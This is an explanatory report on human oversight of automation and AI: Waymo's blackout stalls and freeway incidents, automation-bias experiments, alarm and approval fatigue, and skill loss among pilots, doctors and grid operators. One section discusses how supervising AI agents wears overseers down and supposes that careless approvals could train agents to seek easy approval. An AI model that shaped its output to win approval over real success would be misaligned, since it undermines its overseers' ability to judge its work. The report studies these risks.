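Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline was the fallback when cars had problems they could not resolve on their own, but the event that caused those problems also overloaded the hotline. Most of the reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new rides did not quickly clear the streets.

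SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many cases because staff were too busy to write them down. It also says it cannot clearly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

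Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that several experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's later filing points to the backlog of requests instead. That fits the view of Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, who told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

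Much of what happened in the outage was foreseeable, although Waymo called it a novel challenge. Power cuts are common in California, and each car already had a rule for dark traffic signals. A similar problem had also occurred on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message. But nobody seems to have planned for hundreds of cars using the same cautious rule on the same evening.

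### How requests outrun the staff

A simple calculation shows how fast a backlog can grow. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe Waymo's real workload. Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every 3 minutes, the car asks for help in 5 percent of cases, and a remote worker needs 40 seconds for each request:

Requests per minute = (800 / 3) × 0.05 ≈ 13

Staff needed = 13.3 × (40 / 60) ≈ 9

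If the cars refer 20 percent of cases to a person, 53 requests arrive each minute and the company needs about 36 workers just to keep up. Even then, cars have to wait, because requests come in bunches and some take longer than others. The table uses a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and handling times vary around 40 seconds.

| Share of signals that lead to a request | Staff on duty | Average wait |
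|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | About a minute |
| 5% | 12 | About 3 seconds |
| 20% | 12 | About half an hour |
| 20% | 36 | About 10 seconds |

Twelve workers are a third more than the minimum needed on a normal day. When the share of requests rises to 20 percent, 53 requests arrive each minute and the workers can answer only 18. The backlog grows until about 530 of the 800 cars are standing still. It stops growing only because a waiting car does not reach another signal and so makes no new requests.

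Waymo has since reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At that ratio, the 800 cars in the example would have about 19 workers, who could keep up until the cars requested help at about 11 percent of signals. Waymo presumably has more reserve than this suggests, at least if only one city is in trouble, because it can send requests to staff who usually handle other cities.

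The real demand also seems to have been lower than in the example. Spread evenly over eleven hours, 7,000 dark signals are about 11 a minute. Even if every one had led to a 40-second request, the requests would have kept only about seven workers busy on average. So either the requests were concentrated in the early evening, or they took much longer than 40 seconds, or the system for assigning them worked badly. Waymo confirms that requests spiked.

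Poor assignment of requests to staff is also a plausible cause of the delays. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that the way companies sort and queue requests can create delays that grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Some of the stalled taxis in San Francisco were blocking other taxis. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival may achieve nothing, because the car whose request came first cannot move until another does. Each request describes only one car, so staff would need to see the whole street to know which car to move first.

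### What Waymo disclosed and what it changed

Waymo was slow to release data on the stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference before the state regulator on 9 January 2026, the company's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily published the number of stops, while maintaining that such data is generally confidential. San Francisco still lacked data on where the stops happened and how long each one lasted, which would show, for instance, whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations.

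At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March, Waymo apologised, and one of its managers accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company and the city agreed that firefighters and police should not have to move the cars as often as they do. But Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. Its refusal to discuss the number of remote workers is odd, because it had published approximate worldwide numbers two weeks earlier. Senator Markey's office (2026) later criticised the whole industry for not being open about its remote staff.

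Waymo described several changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so managers can react before the queue gets long. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there enough context to cross without requesting help. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to decide which problems to handle first.

Marking the region is probably the most important change. It lets cars that used to wait for a person's approval decide alone. In the queue example, reducing requests from 20 to 5 percent has the same effect as hiring 27 more workers. But it relies on the cars judging dark intersections correctly. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although Waymo has not said how many of them a person confirmed first.

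### The case for the cars

The harm from blocking an ambulance has to be weighed against the crashes that driverless cars avoid. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In Waymo's safety data, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the distance driven. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95 percent.

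The company did this analysis itself, and one of its adjustments raises the human crash rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. But the analysis uses crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can check which crashes it includes. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people. One weakness of the evidence is that the software keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that many of the recorded miles belong to earlier versions.

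Even with a generous allowance for error, the benefit in ordinary driving is much larger than the known harm from one bad evening, but this may not be true of a worse emergency. Crash statistics cover only the cars and the people they hit, so they leave out harm such as a patient waiting 40 minutes for an ambulance. After an earthquake, a larger fleet could block evacuation routes while remote staff were also dealing with damaged networks. The experiments showed a similar trade-off, with clear gains in routine operation and a drawback that appeared when the automation needed help.

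### When the car does not stop

Later in 2026, Waymo's cars caused problems by continuing to drive. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November.

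The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after those incidents and brought them back gradually from late July.

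Waymo said the November incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company again paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but kept its taxis running on city streets. It then issued a recall, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026). Waymo's safety record is little help in judging California's freeway ban, because the human-driver benchmarks it uses leave out freeways.

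The DMV's statements do not mention any request for remote help, so the cars may have taken the closed lanes for open ones. More remote staff would make no difference in that case, because they can help only if the car detects a problem and requests help. A company can make its cars request help more readily, but then it needs enough staff to respond when a whole city loses power. If the cars request help less often, more of their mistakes happen on the road before anyone sees them. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

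## Do people catch the machine's wrong recommendations?

People catch some of a machine's wrong recommendations but miss many others, even when evidence of the error is on the screen. When a driverless car requests help or software submits a switching plan for a grid operator's approval, human review does little good if the person accepts every recommendation.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an operator overlooks a rising voltage because no alarm has sounded. In a commission error, a person follows advice that other evidence contradicts, as when an operator disconnects a line that the software has flagged as faulty, even though the line's own meters look normal.

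### Eighty students and an unreliable assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the full design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

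The aid gave no instruction on six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure of "about 6" follows from the other numbers in its column.

| Events | Students without the aid | Students with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | About 6 | 2.1 |
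| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still improved the total score, because it was right most of the time. Each event it handled correctly added about 0.13 correct responses, and each event it got wrong removed about 0.52. Assuming the students' behaviour stayed the same, the aid would lower the total score if it were wrong on more than about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for button presses but not for a power grid.

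The students thought the aid announced only 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so too much faith in it does not seem to be the whole explanation for their errors. But those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a colleague would help. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Explaining automation bias to participants beforehand reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

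Pilots made mistakes similar to the students'. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards, they said the message alone would not have been enough reason to do so.

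### Where attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, traced both kinds of error to attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling well, which is usually sensible and causes errors only when the machine fails. They found the problem mainly when operators had competing tasks. It affected experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented it.

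By their account, some people who do check look straight at a contradicting reading and fail to take it in, because they already have an answer.

Skitka's results fit this account only partly. The students' tracking of the moving target did not improve significantly, as it should have if the aid had freed attention from the gauges. Another explanation Skitka offers is that people make less effort when they share a task with a colleague or a computer. That would explain why the pairs did no better, and why students who handed over responsibility made more errors. Both mechanisms probably contribute.

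### What the public can show about trained operators

Newer experiments present the adviser as AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided whether it was their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

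Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer in 20 percent of cases after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they find out more.

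The study is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title suggests. The rates at which people changed their answers include cases where they were right to replace a wrong answer with correct advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random but could not assign people's background in AI, so other differences between people may explain the curve.

The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. They therefore had little basis for rejecting advice on identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn defend the public sample by arguing that relatively junior military staff would do this job and that there is no reason to expect them to decide differently. A public sample can reveal general tendencies, such as the finding that people with better practice scores were less likely to change their answers,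 but it is a poor guide to how often a trained operator would accept bad advice.

A follow-up suggests that trained people behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. When the AI's advice on the easier images was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. Across all trials with the easier images, about half of which included wrong advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent.

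The cadets also considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, as a good supervisor should. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for course credit, and the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT was in wide use. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training explains the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

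### Professionals at work

Some of the most striking figures for working professionals come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among the least experienced and 46 percent among the most experienced.

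Security analysts, who investigate possible attacks on computer systems, do work that is closer to incident response. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes CyberAlly, an AI assistant that the researchers built themselves. It reduced false alarms from 70 to 35 percent and cut investigation time from three hours to one. As the analysts came to trust it, they let it act on its own while they watched, and they reversed some blocks it had imposed by mistake. They evidently caught some errors, but the gains in speed don't measure how many they missed.

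Other teams keep the decision with the analyst. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers working inside a security centre built an agent that collects evidence and drafts reports. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study, after a briefing on its limits. The agent saves tedious work, but an analyst who reads only the evidence it collected may not notice what it left out.

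*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advisers in use in grid control rooms. GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and they decide what to do. Choosing between plans takes more thought than approving one, but every plan could rest on the same mistake.

### Why operators learn to ignore alarms

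If 70 percent of alarms are false, the detector sounds badly made. But even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is a real attack or fault. An alarm catches 99 percent of the real events and goes off wrongly for 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 events:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless event | 999 | 98,901 |

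The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

An operator who dismisses every alarm is right 91 percent of the time but misses every real event. Better detection would hardly change this, because even if the system caught all 100 real events, only 9.1 percent of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the system raised alarms for 0.1 percent of harmless events instead of 1 percent, about half of all alarms would be real.

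Each false alarm gives operators another reason to dismiss the next one. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the 2013 theft of customers' data from the American retailer Target, when the company's detection software raised alerts that were overlooked among many others. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes such alert fatigue to the number of alerts, their uneven quality and their lack of context.

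Only about 1 in 99,000 of the events that the same detector doesn't flag is a real incident, so an operator who checks them will almost never find anything. Operators can therefore learn to trust the detector when it raises no alarm, even as they learn to ignore the alarms it does raise.

An adviser that is nearly always right has a similar effect. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and each takes five minutes to check, an operator spends about 83 hours checking for every error found. That may be well worth it if the error would black out a city, but on any given day the checks will look like wasted time. Experiments support this reasoning: a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

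Calling all of this "bias" is a little unfair to operators. Some of it is a reasonable response to how the machine has performed in their experience, but it becomes dangerous when the rare error is also a severe one.

### When people reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and distrust a machine that is right. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen ignored a correct instruction from their collision-avoidance system, and Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct output from its combat system before shooting down an airliner in 1988. Seeing a machine make one mistake can be enough for people to distrust it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make errors were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a person.

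Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is probably much too high, because it counts anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. The researchers say they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets saw five easy images each, 44 percent of them with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to count people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because people had to change their answer to follow it.

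Whether a person improves on the machine depends on both failures. Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones that the person accepts, and c the share of wrong ones that the person catches and corrects. Then

accuracy of the pair = p × a + (1 − p) × c

A person working with the AI does better than the AI alone only if the person corrects wrong recommendations more often than they overrule right ones. The table assumes the person catches 60 percent of the errors, which is generous given the experiments.

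| AI's accuracy alone | Errors caught per 1,000 recommendations | Share of good advice the person can reject before the pair does worse than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 15% |
| 95% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6% |

As an AI improves, its supervisor has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overrule by mistake. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and to underperform the AI alone when the AI was better. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right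 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

A test of supervisors that counts only the errors they catch is therefore misleading, because someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues for also measuring how often people leave correct output alone. It cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that human overseers can add their own errors and biases.

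### Does supervising AI agents wear people down?

An AI agent may ask for approval many times during one task. Suppose an agent restoring power after a blackout asks an operator to approve 50 switching steps. If careful review takes two minutes per step, the operator would need 100 minutes, while customers wait. After 20 sound requests, the operator is likely to start approving faster. This loss of attention through repeated requests is called approval fatigue. Tired people tend to choose the easiest response, which is to dismiss an alarm but to approve an agent's request.

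Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper presents no new data, and some steps in its argument are much better supported than others.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Users who face repeated requests stop reading them closely | Mostly reports from users and developers of coding agents |
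| Users rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes | Research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents |
| Using AI weakens critical thinking | Measurements on other tasks, including brain activity during essay writing |
| Supervisors lose track of what the system is doing | Analogy with pilots and plant operators |
| Careless approvals train later agents to seek easy approval | Conjecture |

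The first two steps are plausible and agree with the older experiments, but the third is less well supported. Lower brain connectivity while someone writes an essay with AI may only mean that the person is making less effort, and writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. To show that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising, researchers would have to measure how many planted errors the same supervisors catch at the start and again after months of work with an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present no such measurement, though they recommend planting errors as a way to monitor supervisors.

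The last step is a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor's job harder. This could happen unintentionally, but it depends on developers treating approval as proof of good work. They could instead check whether the approved action succeeded.

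Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. They partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that reading explanations takes attention, which is already scarce.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI and that perfect agents are unrealistic. But a supervisor can make even an imperfect agent's results worse. In the table above, a person supervising an agent that is right 99 percent of the time does so by rejecting more than 6 good recommendations in 1,000. That limit assumes that every error does equal harm. If a wrong command could black out a city and a needless rejection causes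 a ten-minute delay, catching one such command may justify hundreds of delays.

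## Do operators lose the skill to take over?

Operators lose some of the skill to take over when a machine does their work, but some skills last much better than others. In simulators, airline pilots still fly fairly well by hand after years of using autopilots, yet many struggle to keep track of the route or work out what has failed. One study of doctors suggests that AI can weaken performance within months, although other explanations fit its results. Grid operators have said they worry about forgetting manual work, but this is weaker evidence than a test of their skills would be.

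Skills usually take months or years to fade, whereas an expert who looks away from an emergency can lose situation awareness in minutes.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers leave people the cases they cannot automate, but that is only the start of the argument in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mainly about industrial control rooms. The rest explains how operators lose the skill to handle those cases:

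1. Operators stop doing the routine work once a machine does it.
2. Physical skill deteriorates without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. That person also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsiness.
3. Knowledge deteriorates too. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice gives them little that they will understand or remember.
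4. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation did.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Automation can take away most of the practice operators get. Suppose a control room has 20 operators and deals with 200 faults a year, so each operator handles about ten. If software takes over 95 percent of the faults, each operator will handle one every two years, and it will probably be difficult.

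Operators may see the problem before their managers do. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few earlier studies, so steps 2 and 3 need evidence on which skills operators lose and how fast.

### Fading, never learning and forgotten procedures

An experienced operator's skill can fade. Someone who spent ten years switching lines by hand may hesitate after five years of watching software do it, but a refresher course should restore much of the skill.

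New operators may never learn the skill, in which case refresher training can't restore it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. A company could therefore automate, see no harm for 20 years, and discover the problem when its older staff retire.

An organisation can also lose the ability to carry out a manual procedure while every employee remains competent. The instructions go out of date, the people who wrote them leave, and equipment that the procedure needs stops working. Spain's failure to test its plan for restarting the grid was a lapse of this kind. Automation did not cause it, since national blackouts are rare anyway, but automation can mean that other manual procedures are used just as rarely.

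### What pilots keep and what they forget

The best evidence on how skills fade comes from pilots, because airlines automated early and simulators make pilots fairly easy to test. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, calculating and recognising abnormal situations.

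Airline pilots who use automation never stop flying altogether, so Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), but only two still practised it even occasionally.

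The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. They strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned altitude five times while descending towards the airport without either aid, compared with no course errors and one altitude error on autopilot. They did much worse when the researchers removed the navigation computer or secretly disabled the warnings of instrument failures.

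| Task | Pilots with a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio navigation beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 |
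| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading is wrong | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. Nearly all of them could operate the old radio equipment. Their errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. When an instrument was faulty, nearly all of them noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the bad altimeter or heading indicator with a working one elsewhere in the cockpit.

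Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. This is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and did not experiment on attention itself, so the inattentive pilots may have been worse at the task all along. The researchers also did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so the study shows which skills were weak but not how far each had declined.

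Other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach along the radio beam that guides aircraft to a runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the beam less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that 30 airline pilots performed basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

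The studies may disagree partly because they measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted large deviations, such as more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while the larger study scored how closely pilots followed the beam. A pilot could become noticeably less precise without making an error large enough for Casner and colleagues to count. The long-haul pilots also had fewer flights on which to practise, so automation may not explain all of their decline.

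The automation in these cockpits follows fixed rules. An AI agent handling incidents would mostly take over diagnosis and planning. Those tasks are closer to the skills Casner's pilots had trouble with than to steering.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected when the airspeed readings disagreed, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting.

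The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. A stalled wing no longer produces enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept it raised. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The original airspeed fault lasted about a minute. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the handover.

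The warning became misleading. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again.

The BEA's findings do not establish that autopilots make pilots forget how to fly, although people often cite this accident as proof. Nobody had measured these pilots' skill at high-altitude hand-flying earlier in their careers, so no one can show that it declined. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which suggests that they never learned the skill rather than lost it. In earlier airspeed failures that the BEA reviewed on similar Airbus aircraft, the crews generally did not carry out the full procedure either, but they kept control.

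Casner's simulator test goes beyond a single accident by putting 16 experienced pilots through a similar failure. Fifteen reached a stall warning. Fourteen then lowered the nose, unlike the Air France co-pilot, but only five added thrust, and half of the 16 set off the warning four or more times. Experienced pilots evidently often have difficulty with this failure, even if the fatal response to it is uncommon.

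### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The clearest study of AI and skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then switched it on or off depending on the date.

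The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
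| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is unlikely to be chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study is observational. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible.

The patients did change, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the two groups probably remain despite the adjustment. Zhou also objects that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The largest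 drops occurred at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those rates may have been high partly by chance.

Skill loss alone also can't easily explain the results with AI on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the patients had stayed the same, doctors using AI should have exceeded the original detection rate of 28.4 percent, but their rate was 25.3 percent. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that doctors became worse at working unaided, and that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because they compared AI-assisted results with those of doctors whose unaided skills had already declined.

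Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had an average of 27 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have looked less carefully because they had become used to help, which is close to what Budzyń and colleagues suggest. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is equally harmful to the patient in either case.

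A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial in *Endoscopy*. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones stayed about the same. The team included developers of the AI system, and a single centre may be unusual, so the study does not disprove the Polish result.

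*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a much larger American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which detection rose when hospitals introduced AI. This is good evidence that the tool helps while it is running, but it does not establish how doctors perform without it.

The comparison with a control room is imperfect because these doctors search for the same kind of object several times a day, whereas grid operators face rare and varied emergencies. An operator whose software handled every routine fault would also get far less manual practice than the Polish doctors did, so losing skill through disuse is a more realistic danger in a control room.

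### What grid operators and software engineers report

In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators considered automation essential because wind and solar power have made the grid harder to balance, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need.

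*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis that appears to draw on the same survey, reports that four in five respondents expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient, and three in five were optimistic about them. One analyst supported automation but asked about the manual fallback: "will we forget how to do it without automation?" Another respondent doubted that operators want the skills that automation brings, such as fixing bugs and learning how algorithms work.

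The answers also show that a manual procedure can stop being a usable fallback even if everyone remembers it, because there may be too few staff to carry it out, which training cannot solve. The Nordic electricity market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, and one operator said that staff could not repeat their present manual tasks every 15 minutes.

Fifteen people are a small sample, and Svensson could not establish how many had received the questionnaire. More importantly, neither publication tested whether operators had become worse at anything. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to give operators the same manual task before automation and again a year or two later, and compare them with operators in a control room that had not automated. Without such a test, these operators' answers are evidence of a reasonable worry but don't show that their skills have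 declined.

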